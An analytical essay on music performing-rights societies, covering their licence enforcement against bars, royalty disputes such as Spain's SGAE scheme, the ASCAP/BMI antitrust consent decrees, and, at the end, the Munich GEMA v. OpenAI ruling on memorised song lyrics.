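The letters and calls help explain why owners pay anyway. ASCAP says that most comply at that stage. Suppose that all but 150 of the 30,000 owners agree to pay after letters, calls and visits. Then 38 lawsuits would give each remaining owner about a 25 per cent chance of being sued. An owner can safely ignore the first letter, but her risk rises as others give in, because the society has fewer owners left to sue.

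Not all owners make this calculation. Some pay once they learn the law requires it. Others may pay because their business could not survive losing a lawsuit, even if the odds of that are low. Tadpole's, a bar near Tampa, closed in 2015 because it could not afford a $30,000 settlement with BMI. The threat has no effect on owners who do not believe it or never notice it. One owner ignored at least nine letters from ASCAP because he thought they were "bogus", and had to pay $10,500 in damages and about $3,300 more. Ottobar's owner said that BMI's letters might have been thrown out with the junk mail, and that she had thought her licences from other societies covered everything.

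### How fees pay for enforcement

ASCAP collected a record $1.945 billion in 2025 and had $1.759 billion available for royalties (Cantrell, 2026, *ASCAP Posts Record-Breaking $1.945 Billion In Revenue*). The difference of $186 million was just under 10 per cent of revenue. US licences brought in $1.471 billion and foreign sources $474 million (Music Business Worldwide, *ASCAP paid out a record $1.76bn to songwriters and publishers in 2025*). BMI's expenses have also typically been about 10 per cent of revenue. Since becoming a for-profit business, BMI has planned to keep about 15 per cent, which leaves about 5 per cent as profit.

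Societies use part of the money they keep to find and pursue unlicensed venues. This makes the threat of a lawsuit credible, so users keep paying. Few small venues pay enough in fees to cover the cost of pursuing them. At ten per cent, the society's share of Fosters' annual fee would have been $606, which had to cover the calls, the letters and two visits by BMI representatives. Its share of the Blue Moon's fee would have been about $116 a year. Courts often make the loser pay the society's legal costs, but fees from other users have to cover the earlier work and the cases that never reach judgment.

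A society can spend more on pursuing one bar than the bar will ever pay and still gain, if other owners hear about the case. BMI promoted the television report on Fosters on its website. Lawyers also spread the warning. In an article on the Blue Moon and Frisky Frogs, Dorsey tells businesses that they ignore a licence offer "at [their] peril".

The same process can run in reverse. Suppose a society can afford 40 lawsuits a year and owners will pay only if their chance of being sued is at least 20 per cent. The threat of a lawsuit then works against up to 200 holdouts. If 2,000 owners refuse together, the chance falls to 2 per cent, more owners stop paying, and the society has less money for lawsuits. A new society starts in this weak position, as ASCAP did.

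### Complaints of extortion

Many small businesses resent the way the societies collect fees. A Mississippi nightclub owner whom BMI sued called its fees legal "extortion". Techdirt, a technology blog, described the Fosters case as a shakedown, noting that BMI began writing to the restaurant in September 2009 but did not send anyone to check for music until May 2010. Les Meyer, who owns a winery in rural Nebraska, told The Pew Charitable Trusts about a caller who would not identify himself and threatened to sue. The caller asked whether customers could get up and dance. When Meyer said he wouldn't be offended if they did, the caller claimed that the winery offered dances and owed a higher fee.

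Meyer, who also lobbies for Nebraska's wineries, helped persuade the state to pass a law on how the societies' representatives behave. It bans deceptive acts, requires representatives to disclose whom they work for, and sets fines for abusive language and "coercive conduct". Oregon, Colorado and Washington passed similar laws, which let venue owners or the state attorney general sue.

ASCAP and BMI say they support these laws and train their staff to be professional. They argue that music is an ordinary business expense, which an ASCAP executive compared to napkins and salt. BMI says very few of its customers end up in court. An Oregon legislator who had heard bar owners' complaints also sympathised with the societies, because many owners ignored them.

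The word "extortion" is misleading where the venue owes the money, and Meyer came to realise that the callers' claims were accurate. The stronger complaint is about bargaining power. A society can threaten a bar with damages of $150,000 a song, although judges often award less than $10,000. The owner can find out what a judge would award only by risking having to pay both sides' lawyers, so she may settle for more than the case is worth. Rules against rude or deceptive callers don't reduce this pressure to settle.

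## Where the societies fail songwriters and businesses

When a society pays the wrong songwriter, the one who was owed the money often can't tell. To check her royalties, she would need to know how often every venue played her song, and she relies on the society to collect that information. Underpayment by a society can therefore also be a diffuse harm.

### Money that misses the people on stage

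The U.S. Copyright Office's inquiry into the societies drew more than 5,000 public comments, over 4,865 of them nearly identical, according to its *Issues Related to Performing Rights Organizations*. In November 2025, the Office sent Congress a summary (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025). It reports the commenters' claims, not the Office's findings, and the Office made no new recommendations.

The National Independent Venue Association (NIVA), a trade group, reported from its own unpublished study that performers had written 94 per cent of the songs they played in small venues. NIVA added that many of these performers belong to no society. Another group of commenters, the RITE Royalties Coalition, cited surveys of local music scenes in which 45 to 60 per cent of "local creatives" were unaffiliated.

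If both figures apply to the same performers, and unaffiliated performers play as many songs as the others, then 42 to 56 per cent of the songs played in small venues would belong to people no society can pay. Another 38 to 52 per cent would belong to society members playing their own work, and the remaining 6 per cent would be covers. The estimate is rough because "local creatives" may include many people who never perform, and because NIVA's members would benefit from lower fees.

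Members who play their own songs have a stronger complaint than performers who never joined. A society owes its members royalties, but it divides most of the money from bars according to what radio and streaming services play. When non-members play their own songs, the society owes them nothing, but the venue has paid for a licence it did not need for those songs. NIVA argues that small venues end up subsidising a pool of money for other people.

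Even so, a venue where most of the music is original can't safely drop its licences. If a band plays 20 songs, and each has an independent 6 per cent chance of being a cover, 71 per cent of shows will include at least one cover.

Several commenters reported that some venues deduct the cost of licences from artists' pay, so a songwriter may help pay for a licence to play her own songs and receive none of the licence fee. BMI called this unfair and improper, but said it does not see the arrangements directly.

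None of the societies that replied accepted that their data collection disadvantages lesser-known songwriters. Their main remedy is still self-reporting by performers. Richard Paul, an independent songwriter without big hits, said he was paid after he sent in his set lists. He also said ASCAP does not forward the lists to BMI, which would leave his BMI co-writers with no record of the show.

The National Independent Talent Organization has heard many times that reporting is too cumbersome for the money it brings in. SESAC, a smaller society with about 15,000 members, receives just over 17,000 set lists a year, little more than one per member. GMR's licences instead require users to report, but GMR admits that some send incomplete or deliberately manipulated data and that some venues cannot feasibly report at all.

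Being able to move to a competitor gives an unknown songwriter little protection, although the societies also argue that dissatisfied songwriters can do so. SESAC and GMR accept members by invitation only, and every society that answered the Office's question about gaps in royalty data uses proxy or survey data for some of its payments. If she left ASCAP for BMI, her royalties would probably still depend on what the radio plays.

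BMI also argues in its defence that the complaints come from businesses that want to pay less, not from its songwriters. The businesses do have that motive. But songwriters' silence is weak evidence that the payments are correct, since lesser-known writers may have no way to know, as one commenter suggested.

### Spain's late-night television scheme

Some members of SGAE, Spain's national society, allegedly exploited its payment rules for years. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Court rules that Spanish authors society SGAE abused its position*, television stations played certain members' music throughout the night, which gave those members a larger share of the royalties. Spaniards called the scheme "la rueda" (the wheel).

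Suppose a channel pays a society €3 million a year, and the society divides the money among composers by minutes of music broadcast. The channel plays 200 minutes of music a day to an average audience of one million, and 100 minutes a night to an average audience of 20,000. The night-time composers would receive a third of the money, or €1 million. If the society also weighted the minutes by audience size, they would receive about 1 per cent, or €30,000.

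Better monitoring would not have prevented this, because the stations did play the music. Even with a perfect census of every minute played, the night-time composers would have received full payment, since the flaw was in the rule that converted minutes into royalties.

Police raided SGAE's headquarters in June 2017 and searched several regional broadcasters. They arrested 18 people, according to El Plural's *18 detenido en la 'Operación Rueda' contra la SGAE*. Investigators suspected that some members had made tiny changes to works and that television employees had taken part. A broadcaster could also gain if it owned publishing rights in the music, because it would get some of its licence fee back as royalties.

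By February 2020, Spain's National Court was investigating the role of 14 television channels, including the public broadcaster RTVE, in a possible fraud. Del Valle (2020), in *Spain*, put the amount at €100 million between 2006 and 2011, which was an estimate made during an investigation, not a court finding.

Other members of SGAE would have borne the loss, since a society divides a fixed pot of fees. If the scheme took €20 million a year and SGAE had about 97,000 members, as it does now, the average loss was about €206 a member each year. A composer could easily have missed a shortfall of that size, or blamed it on a bad year for her music. The people who gained from the scheme had far more at stake and knew what was happening.

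CISAC, the international federation of authors' societies, expelled SGAE in 2019 and readmitted it in 2021, after SGAE had reformed its governance and changed the makeup of its board. CISAC had some leverage because SGAE depends on foreign societies to collect money for its members abroad. That income came to €40.2 million in 2025, about a tenth of SGAE's record revenue of €393.4 million, according to CISAC's *SGAE distributed 360 million euros among over 97,000 members in 2025*. The recovery in revenue shows that users kept paying SGAE, but not whether it now divides the money fairly.

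### Claims that a venue cannot check

Businesses often can't tell whether a society represents any of the music they play. To find out, a venue has to know which songs it will play and who owns them, but a bar owner may not know what a band will play until the band plays it. A song may also have several writers who belong to different societies, and in practice the venue needs permission for every share. Even a venue with a licence from every society would lack permission for songs whose owners belong to none.

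A court can make a society's fees harder to contest by putting the burden of proof on the business. Spanish courts used to assume that SGAE managed the rights of practically all musicians, according to a case summary by Creative Commons. When SGAE sued the owner of a disco bar for fees from 2002 to 2005, he had to show that the music he played was not managed by SGAE. He succeeded in 2006, but most bar owners would struggle to do the same because they keep no record of the music they play.

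In the United States, GMR started in 2013, Pro Music Rights in 2018 and AllTrack in 2019, and the consent decrees that bind ASCAP and BMI do not cover them. A new society does not necessarily offer businesses more music. When a fourth society signed up writers from the older ones, television stations had to buy a fourth licence to keep the coverage they already had, according to the committee that negotiates for them. Hotels complained that no existing society cut its price to reflect the loss of writers. ASCAP replied that repertoires have grown, and that users now pay the true market value of some rights.

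Even a society with a tiny repertoire can be a threat to bars. Suppose a new society has a share in one of every 1,000 songs that bars play. A bar that plays 200 songs a week has about an 18 per cent chance of playing at least one of them in any week, and will almost certainly play several in a year. Each song could cost the bar $750 or more in statutory damages. A licence for a few hundred dollars then looks like cheap insurance, and it looks just as cheap if the society has exaggerated its repertoire and the owner can't tell.

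### Pro Music Rights and AllTrack

Pro Music Rights has claimed 7.4 per cent of the American market, based on an estimated two million works, some of which came from its own AI music program. The number of works is a poor measure of market share, because many songs are never performed. BMI points out that the four established societies already account for essentially all the copyrighted music that Americans perform. It also doubts that everything in Pro Music Rights' database is a real song, citing examples such as "goodish mesothelioma", credited to an artist called Trebledur27.

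BMI competes with Pro Music Rights and so has an interest in discrediting it. Another commenter, Sarah Weiser, went further and alleged that the catalogue consists largely of fabricated works. Pro Music Rights told the Copyright Office that it gives its members itemised statements and lets licensees see usage in real time. It did not answer its critics in the second round of comments. In February 2025, its parent company announced that Pro Music Rights had received official federal recognition, on the grounds that the Office had named it in a public notice. The Office replied that the mention had no effect on the company's legitimacy or legal status.

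Pro Music Rights has presented itself as the victim of larger companies. It sued more than two dozen music businesses, alleging they might have conspired to shut it out and keep prices too low. Pro Music Rights (2020) attached the complaint to comments it sent to the Justice Department. In July 2020, several defendants and the company agreed to end the claims against them permanently, which Bloomberg Law took as a sign of settlements. Judge Meyer ruled against Pro Music Rights in the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*.

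Pro Music Rights' dispute with Meijer, a Midwestern supermarket chain, shows what can happen when a business tries to check a repertoire. Pro Music Rights sued in 2020, claiming that a Meijer employee had agreed online to license 256 stores for five years at $50 a month each, ticked a box to accept the terms, and paid with Meijer's credit card. It demanded $6,264,138.03, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Pro Music Rights sues supermarket giant Meijer for alleged non payment*.

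Meijer gave a very different version when it asked the court to dismiss the case. It said the employee had wanted to browse the catalogue and ask about prices, but had to create an account and enter his personal bank details to get into the website. Within hours, it said, $4,300 had left his bank account and he had received an invoice for more than $9,500. Both versions are claims by parties to the lawsuit.

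The sum demanded is puzzling even if Pro Music Rights' account is correct. At $50 a month per store, 256 stores would owe $768,000 over five years, about an eighth of the claim. The contract also allowed for taxes, processing fees and yearly increases, but the increases alone would explain the difference only if the fee had more than doubled every year.

The complaints about AllTrack are milder, and AllTrack has answered them. BMI said a user needed at least two details, such as a title and a songwriter, to search AllTrack's repertoire, so nobody could look up everything by one writer. AllTrack replied that one detail was enough, that anyone could search at any time, and that the results showed the same kinds of data as BMI's. Anyone could have tested those claims on AllTrack's website.

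Critics also accused AllTrack of using famous performers to make its repertoire look more valuable. Its homepage showed the singer Billy Ray Cyrus, but BMI could find only one of his songs in which AllTrack had an interest, and that interest was partial. The rock band No Doubt also appeared, although GMR said all the band's members belonged to other societies. The RITE Royalties Coalition accepted that AllTrack represented a composition No Doubt had recorded, but called the use of the band's image "disingenuous at best".

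AllTrack said that it advertises performers only when it represents rights in works they have performed, and that thousands of businesses have played its music. Both claims may be true, but they don't show a bar owner whether the whole repertoire is worth the fee. Rights in one song by a famous singer would be enough to justify the picture on the homepage.

BMI argues that existing law can deal with dishonest societies, since 27 states now have music licensing laws of the kind Nebraska passed. Many of these laws also require societies to disclose their repertoires, and nearly all let businesses sue. But a bar is unlikely to hire a lawyer over a demand for $600 a year, so a society could overcharge thousands of bars without any of them finding it worthwhile to sue.

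### Songview and its limits

ASCAP and BMI spent more than three years reconciling their records before launching Songview, a free public database, in December 2020. It lists the writers, publishers and ownership shares of more than 20 million works, which make up over 90 per cent of the music performed in the United States. In September 2025, SESAC and GMR agreed to add their data.

Businesses welcomed Songview but complained that they could not rely on it. Broadcasters objected to a disclaimer about its legal reliability, and streaming services said they could not download the data in bulk in a useful form. The MIC Coalition, which represents music users, said an unsympathetic observer might call it a "Potemkin database". ASCAP replied that it updates its information every night and that licensees should have full confidence in it.

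A promise not to sue may protect a bar better than more accurate data would. BMI says it will not sue over a song that was missing from its database when the business played it. If every society had to make that promise, businesses could rely on the lists, and a society that hid its repertoire could not sue over it. Some commenters proposed a similar rule, under which societies that failed to keep a central database up to date could not claim statutory damages. Others suggested protecting venues that hold licences from the four main societies but accidentally host a performance of a song from a newer one.

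Songview's planned expansion leaves out AllTrack and Pro Music Rights, the societies whose repertoires businesses find hardest to check. A bar owner also can't use Songview to find out what a live band will play. For recorded background music, she can avoid the problem by subscribing to a commercial service that has already cleared the songs. Songview doesn't help underpaid songwriters either, because it shows who owns a song but not how often venues played it or what the society paid.

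### The European Union's rules

EU Directive 2014/26 regulates how societies treat their members. Members must meet at least once a year to appoint the directors and vote on the general policy for distributing money. Directors must declare conflicts of interest. Each society must publish an audited annual report and its distribution policy, and tell each rights holder every year how much it has collected for them, paid them and deducted. It must also have a complaints procedure and give written reasons when it rejects a member's complaint.

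Some of the rules address unverifiable claims. Societies and for-profit licensing companies must tell a business which works they represent if it makes a justified request. A society that can't determine its exact repertoire may instead describe the types of works it covers, and a society that wanted to stay vague could try to use this exception.

The directive also lets songwriters choose which categories of rights to give a society, so a composer could leave live performance with one society and move streaming to another. It can take a long time for songwriters to get this choice in practice. In Spain, the competition authority began investigating SGAE in 2017, after other societies complained that it made members hand over all their rights. The authority found that this in effect stopped members from moving some of their rights to rivals such as Unison, and fined SGAE €2.95 million.

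Spain's National Court struck down the fine, although a court in Barcelona ruled in Unison's favour. Santos (2026) reported on 31 October, in *El Supremo anula la sentencia que dejó sin sanción a la SGAE*, that the Supreme Court had annulled the National Court's decision, about nine years after the investigation began. The case concerned competition law, so it is only indirect evidence about the directive. But it is telling that the complaints came from rival societies, which stood to gain whole catalogues, while each member had much less reason to fight.

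Members' votes are also an imperfect protection against insiders. The directive allows a society to give more votes to members who receive more money, as long as the rule is fair and proportionate. In a scheme like the wheel, members with inflated royalties could then get extra votes and use them to defend the payment rules.

The annual reports might not expose such a scheme either. A society's accounts can correctly show that it collected €3 million from a channel and paid €3 million to composers, even if a third of the money went to music that hardly anyone heard. To spot the problem, members would need to see payments by time of day alongside audience figures, which the directive does not require societies to publish.

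## Antitrust law and the societies' market power

Pooling lets songwriters afford to detect infringement, but it also stops them from competing on price. If every songwriter licensed her own work, a radio station that thought one song too expensive could play another. When songwriters all sell through one society, the station pays a single fee and saves nothing by choosing one song over another. In most industries, American law treats competitors who set a price together as a cartel.

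The antitrust risk comes mainly from selling licences jointly, rather than from jointly looking for infringers. In a footnote to *BMI v. CBS* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a hypothetical ASCAP that policed the market and sued infringers but issued no licences. The Court thought that its members could hardly be breaking antitrust law by failing to provide a common agent to license each use. Under that arrangement, though, a bar owner who wanted to obey the law would have to find and pay every songwriter separately.

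### The radio dispute and the first decrees

ASCAP's songs made up about 98 per cent of the music performed in the United States when the government sued it in 1941, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Radio stations could hardly operate without them. In 1939, broadcasters founded and financed BMI to strengthen their bargaining position, as the Congressional Research Service's *Music Licensing* (2020) explains. ASCAP's radio licences ran out at the end of 1940, and it demanded a large increase in fees. The networks refused, and from 1 January 1941 they played BMI's songs and music that was out of copyright, such as Stephen Foster's, instead of ASCAP's. After ten months, ASCAP settled for much less than it had asked.

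The boycott worked because a network, unlike a bar owner who let the band take requests, could control what music it played. The Justice Department also later noted that ASCAP had the most power over users who cannot anticipate or track their music, such as live venues.

In December 1940 the Department called the dispute "a private war at the expense of the public". It had brought a case against ASCAP in 1934, but obtained a recess mid-trial and never returned to court. This time it filed criminal charges on 5 February 1941 and a civil suit three weeks later. It alleged that ASCAP's members had agreed to license only through the society, that ASCAP sold only blanket licences, and that large publishers controlled the society and how it divided its money. In comments to the Department, iHeartMedia (2019), the largest owner of American radio stations, says it had also accused ASCAP of charging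 stations a share of their revenue from programmes that contained no music, and of refusing to give users a complete list of its repertoire.

ASCAP agreed to a consent decree on 4 March. Nine days later, the society, its president and its entire board were convicted of the criminal charges after pleading no contest. BMI, which also sold only blanket licences, accepted a decree of its own that year.

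### What the decrees require

ASCAP may hold only non-exclusive rights, so a member can still license a song directly to a television station. A station with a blanket licence has little reason to buy a direct licence, because it would pay for the song twice. The decree therefore requires ASCAP to offer broadcasters a "per-program" licence, whose fee depends on which programmes contain ASCAP music that the station has not licensed elsewhere.

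Suppose a station makes 100 programmes and can choose between a blanket licence for $10,000 and a per-program licence that charges $150 for each programme using the society's music. If it buys the music for 40 programmes directly from songwriters, it still owes $10,000 under the blanket licence, but only $9,000 under the per-program licence. The saving gives songwriters some chance to compete with their own society. The per-program licence also creates work, since someone has to establish which programmes used ASCAP's music.

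ASCAP must grant a licence to anyone who asks in writing, unless the applicant has failed to pay fees that are clearly owed. It may not charge similar businesses different fees. If ASCAP and a user cannot agree on a fee within 60 days, the user can ask a federal court in New York, known as the rate court, to set a reasonable one, and ASCAP has to prove that its own proposal is reasonable. ASCAP's decree has provided for a rate court since 1950. BMI's decree had no such provision when *BMI v. CBS* reached the Supreme Court, but gained one in 1994.

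The 1950 amendments followed a lawsuit by cinemas, *Alden-Rochelle v. ASCAP* (1948). Film producers already negotiated with copyright owners for the right to put music on a soundtrack, and could have bought the performance rights at the same time. The judge saw no efficiency reason for ASCAP to license those rights collectively, and the amended decree barred ASCAP from licensing cinemas for film music. Producers and songwriters soon developed a competitive market for the rights.

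A rate court cannot simply copy the fees that other users have accepted, because they may have accepted them under pressure. In a 2012 case about MobiTV, a mobile television company, the Second Circuit held that the court must take ASCAP's monopoly power into account. Litigation is also expensive. In a passage that iHeartMedia quotes, the Justice Department complained in 2000 that ASCAP had resisted offering a reasonable per-program licence and forced stations that wanted one into long court fights. A bar that pays $400 a year would lose money by fighting over its own fee, so it benefits mainly when a larger user or a trade association wins and the ban on discrimination extends the result to similar businesses.

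### *BMI v. CBS*

In December 1969, the president of the CBS television network wrote to ASCAP and BMI asking for a licence priced by how much of their music the network used. Both replied that they would treat the letter as an application under their decrees, neither of which provided for such a licence. CBS sued instead of negotiating further. It lost after an eight-week trial, but an appeals court ruled that the blanket licence for networks was price-fixing and therefore illegal in itself.

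American courts judge most business agreements by the "rule of reason", examining how each one affects competition. But they presume that a practice is illegal, without investigating its effects, if experience has shown that it is almost always harmful. Price-fixing by competitors is the standard example. This presumption makes it clear to businesses what they may not do, and spares courts long economic inquiries that are often fruitless.

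The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court by eight votes to one. Justice Byron White accepted that the songwriters had literally fixed a price, but noted that two business partners do the same when they decide what to charge. He concluded that the blanket licence did not belong to the class of agreements that nearly always restrict competition.

The difficulty of detecting infringement was central to this conclusion. White thought that monitoring most uses took "an organization of rather large size", and that having too many organisations duplicate the work would be inefficient. Even CBS accepted that individual licences for radio stations, nightclubs and restaurants would be prohibitively expensive. Without some collective arrangement, the market that antitrust law was meant to protect would barely exist.

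White also regarded the blanket licence as a different product from the songs in it. It gave a user immediate access to millions of works, which no songwriter could offer alone, and whoever sold it had to set its price. Songwriters had not agreed to stop selling their own licences individually, and the decree protected their freedom to sell them.

The argument about policing applied better to bars than to CBS. The network would have needed between 4,000 and 8,000 individual licences a year, which a large company could manage. ASCAP also already relied on the networks' own records to divide their fees. White conceded that a blanket licence was less obviously justified for a network, and that new technology might weaken the case further. But he noted that the licence still spared ASCAP from checking that a network used no more music than it had paid for.

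The Court held only that the blanket licence was not automatically illegal. It left open whether the licence was unreasonable on a full examination, and returned the case to the appeals court. Justice John Paul Stevens, the dissenter, would have decided that question immediately and ruled against the societies. He objected to their refusal to sell anything less than the whole repertoire. ASCAP had refused NBC's 1971 request for a licence covering 2,217 songs. Since a network paid the same for a prime-time hit as for an unknown tune behind a soap opera, a new songwriter could not enter the market by offering a discount. Stevens found it difficult to see why ASCAP could not charge by use, since it already calculated royalties that way. His argument is strong for networks but does not apply to bars, where ASCAP has no comparable records.

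In 1980, the appeals court upheld the licence because CBS had not shown that it restrained competition. ASCAP's comments to the Justice Department (2019) treat the ruling as a vindication of collective licensing. iHeartMedia replies that CBS had alternatives to the blanket licence only because the decrees required them. If so, the ruling gives less support to a blanket licence without a decree.

### Exclusive contracts and shared songs

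In May 2016, the government asked a court to hold ASCAP in contempt for breaking the ban on exclusive rights. The Department of Justice's *Petition of the United States for an Order to Show Cause* (2016) describes about 150 contracts, the earliest from around 2008, that gave ASCAP "the exclusive right" to license a member's works and so restricted competition for customers. The clause was not in the standard membership agreement. ASCAP put it into separate deals with the owners of valuable catalogues, which also offered them advances, guaranteed payments or loans to keep them from choosing BMI or SESAC.

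*On Heels of DOJ Antitrust Contempt Action, Congress Told to Roll Back*, a post on DisCo, a technology trade group's blog, reports that ASCAP paid $1.75 million to settle the contempt action. That was about $11,700 per contract, and less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The breach was clear from the wording of the contracts, but it went on for roughly eight years before the government went to court.

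A second dispute concerned songs with several owners. In 2020, for example, Paul McCartney belonged to ASCAP, while John Lennon's estate belonged to GMR. Under "full-work" licensing, ASCAP's licence alone would let a bar play a song the two men wrote together. Under "fractional" licensing, ASCAP licenses only McCartney's share, so the bar also needs GMR's permission.

The Justice Department announced in August 2016 that the decrees required full-work licensing. ASCAP and BMI had argued that they sometimes lacked the rights to license a whole song. But a federal judge ruled the next month that BMI's decree allowed fractional licensing, and the Second Circuit upheld that decision in December 2017. ASCAP's decree has similar wording.

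The difference grows with the number of writers. Suppose a song has four writers, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of belonging to ASCAP or BMI. Under fractional licensing, a bar with licences from both societies would be fully covered for about 66 per cent (0.9⁴) of such songs. Under full-work licensing, it would be covered for 99.99 per cent, because only one of the four writers would need to belong to either society.

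### Why more societies can mean higher fees

SESAC (founded in 1930), GMR and the newer societies are not bound by consent decrees. They do not have to license everyone who asks, and there is no rate court to set their fees. In 2015, the U.S. Copyright Office noted a concern that this unequal treatment encouraged "regulatory arbitrage", in which businesses move to wherever the rules are weakest. Businesses that use music told the Office in 2025 that fractional licensing had made the problem worse.

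These societies face some limits on their fees. The committee that negotiates for commercial radio stations sued SESAC under antitrust law in 2012, and in 2015 SESAC agreed to binding arbitration of its fees. Federal Copyright Royalty Judges set what SESAC and GMR receive from college stations outside the NPR network, and in November 2026 the judges announced a cost-of-living adjustment for 2027, according to Radio & Television Business Report's *Cost-of-Living Rate Hikes Come To College Radio* (2026).

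Having more sellers usually lowers prices because customers can switch between them, but not when customers have to buy from all of them. Economists call products that customers need together Cournot complements. iHeartMedia cites this theory to argue that licenses from several societies with indispensable repertoires can cost more in total than a license from a single monopolist.

Suppose that 1,200 bars would host live music if licences were free, and that one bar gives it up for each dollar added to the total yearly fee. If the total is P dollars, then 1,200 − P bars pay it. Ignore the societies' costs. A single society would maximise

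P × (1,200 − P),

which means charging $600. Six hundred bars would pay, and the society would collect $360,000.

Now split the repertoire between two societies, and suppose that every bar needs both licences. If each charged $300, the total would still be $600 and each society would collect $180,000. But either could do better by raising its fee to $450. Only 450 bars would remain, but they would pay it $202,500. The other society, still charging $300, would fall to $135,000. The society that raised its fee gains $22,500 and ignores the $45,000 that its rival loses. The rival has the same incentive, and neither can gain by changing its fee only when both charge $400. With n societies, each charges 1,200/(n + 1) dollars:

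| Societies a bar must pay | Fee to each | Total fee per bar | Bars that pay | Societies' combined income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600 | $600 | 600 | $360,000 |
| 2 | $400 | $800 | 400 | $320,000 |
| 3 | $300 | $900 | 300 | $270,000 |
| 4 | $240 | $960 | 240 | $230,400 |

Bars lose from each split, and so do songwriters as a group, but the songwriters who leave can gain a great deal. If a single society divided its $360,000 by use, the writers of 5 per cent of the music would receive $18,000. If they formed their own society and bars could not avoid their songs, they could collect $160,000, because in this model a small repertoire would then give a society as much market power as a large one.

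The example exaggerates the effect in the United States. Rate courts restrain ASCAP and BMI, and a business that plays only recorded music can buy a service that has already cleared the rights. Competition between societies can also bring songwriters better service and faster payment. But the model's main assumption nearly holds for live venues, since fractional licensing lets even a minor co-writer's society demand a separate fee.

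Buyers can respond by pooling too. The radio committee sued GMR in 2016, alleging that GMR abused its market power by selling its catalogue only as a whole. The committee represented almost every commercial station, and GMR countersued, calling it a buyers' cartel. They settled in 2022.

### National territories in Europe

In Europe, the main competition dispute was over licenses that stopped at national borders. Most countries had one dominant society, and the societies licensed each other's repertoires through reciprocal agreements. The French society could license German songs, for example, but only for use in France. A company that wanted to broadcast across Europe by satellite or over the internet had to get a license from a society in every country.

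The European Commission ruled in 2008 that 24 societies in the international federation CISAC had broken competition law, partly by coordinating these territorial limits, but it imposed no fines. CISAC and many of the societies challenged the ruling in court, arguing that each society kept to its own country because it needed people there to detect unlicensed music.

In 2013, the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's finding of coordination against nearly all the societies. It held that the Commission had not proved coordination or ruled out that the societies behaved similarly because they needed local monitoring. The court did not overturn the Commission's objections to clauses that granted exclusive rights or stopped songwriters from choosing a foreign society. The monitoring argument is convincing for bars, where a society may have to send someone to listen, but weaker for the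 internet, where a society can often check a service from another country.

### Whether to keep the decrees

The Justice Department began another review of the decrees in 2019 and received more than 800 submissions. It closed the review in January 2021 without taking action (Cantrell, 2021, *Department of Justice Ends ASCAP/BMI Consent Decree Review Without Action*). Makan Delrahim, then head of the Antitrust Division, nevertheless criticized permanent decrees. In *Statement of the Department of Justice* (2021), he argued that markets set fees better than old court orders do, and that compulsory licensing takes away an owner's basic right to refuse a sale. He recommended a review every five years.

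ASCAP wanted to replace its decree with a temporary one and eventually have none. The temporary decree would have kept non-exclusive rights, licences on request, the rate court and alternatives to the blanket licence. ASCAP argued that courts had abandoned much of the thinking behind the 1941 case. They no longer assume that exclusive contracts or different prices for different customers are harmful, and in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) the Supreme Court held that merely charging monopoly prices is not illegal. iHeartMedia answered that *Trinko* concerned a company acting alone, whereas ASCAP sells on behalf of competitors who have combined. iHeartMedia has the better argument on that point, because antitrust law has always been stricter with agreements between competitors.

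ASCAP's point about its customers is stronger. Google, Apple and Amazon are far larger than any society, and they have the data and staff to negotiate with major publishers directly. But size may not be enough if a publisher can threaten to withdraw its songs. In 2013, large publishers, including Sony, tried to withdraw digital rights from ASCAP and negotiate separately with Pandora, then a young streaming service. A judge later found that Pandora had to close, risk ruinous liability for infringement or accept Sony's terms. The rate courts ruled that the decrees did not allow publishers to withdraw only their digital rights.

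Many broadcasters also use the alternatives that the decrees guarantee. By iHeartMedia's count, more than a fifth of the radio committee's local stations and over 450 television stations held per-program licences in 2019. The rules on access and equal treatment matter more for bars, which can rarely choose between societies or predict what a band will play.

The strongest argument for changing the rules is that they treat societies unequally. The decrees hold down the fees of the two largest societies, which gives owners of sought-after songs an incentive to move to smaller ones. Ending the decrees would remove that incentive, but bars would still need licenses from several indispensable societies and would have no rate court. Applying the same basic rules to every society with an indispensable repertoire would fix the imbalance and keep the protection for bars. The Justice Department cannot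 do this by amending the existing decrees, because they bind only ASCAP and BMI. It would have to bring new cases, or Congress would have to change the law.

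## How collecting societies detect AI developers' use of songs

An investigator can catch a bar using a song because the band plays it in front of her. An AI developer copies songs on its own servers and rarely publishes a list of them. A songwriter can't tell from the finished model's outputs whether her song was copied, because most of them resemble no single song. She also won't hear most of them. Suno, an American company whose software turns written requests into recordings, had more than 10 million users by May 2024, and unless a user publishes a recording, only people with its web address can play it.

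The use of some songs can be detected from a model's output, because a model trained many times on the same text or tune may memorise it and reproduce it when given the right prompt. GEMA, the German collecting society for music, won two lawsuits in Munich using such prompts.

### GEMA v. OpenAI

In the first case, GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of nine German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", using plain questions such as what the chorus was or how the first verse went. Some tests used GPT-4, and others used custom chatbots based on GPT-4o, in which the lawyers had switched off web search so that the words had to come from the model. ChatGPT returned altered versions of all nine lyrics, which the Munich Regional Court found clearly recognisable (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch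 KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025).

OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked these answers. To show that a user could make ChatGPT produce almost anything, OpenAI wrote a puzzle of 13 questions, including what six times six is and which goalkeeper called Manuel won the 2014 World Cup with Germany. Strung together, the answers formed lines from "Atemlos" and another of the songs, "36 Grad". The court thought this example helped GEMA, whose own questions were nothing like those in the puzzle.

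The court concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics. Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained on them, and the texts were too long and complex to match by chance. Even if a lyricist had only two plausible choices for each word, the chance of matching a 50-word verse would be 1 in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion.

OpenAI replied that its models reflect patterns learned from the whole training set. The court held that it did not matter how memorisation works. An MP3 file discards part of a recording, and some JPEG files spread a picture's information around the file, but both can be copies in law. If simple questions can make a model output the lyrics, the model contains a copy of them. EU law lets developers copy works to analyse them for patterns unless the owner objects, but the court held that this exception does not cover copies that stay in the finished model. It also held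 OpenAI responsible for the output, not the person typing the question.

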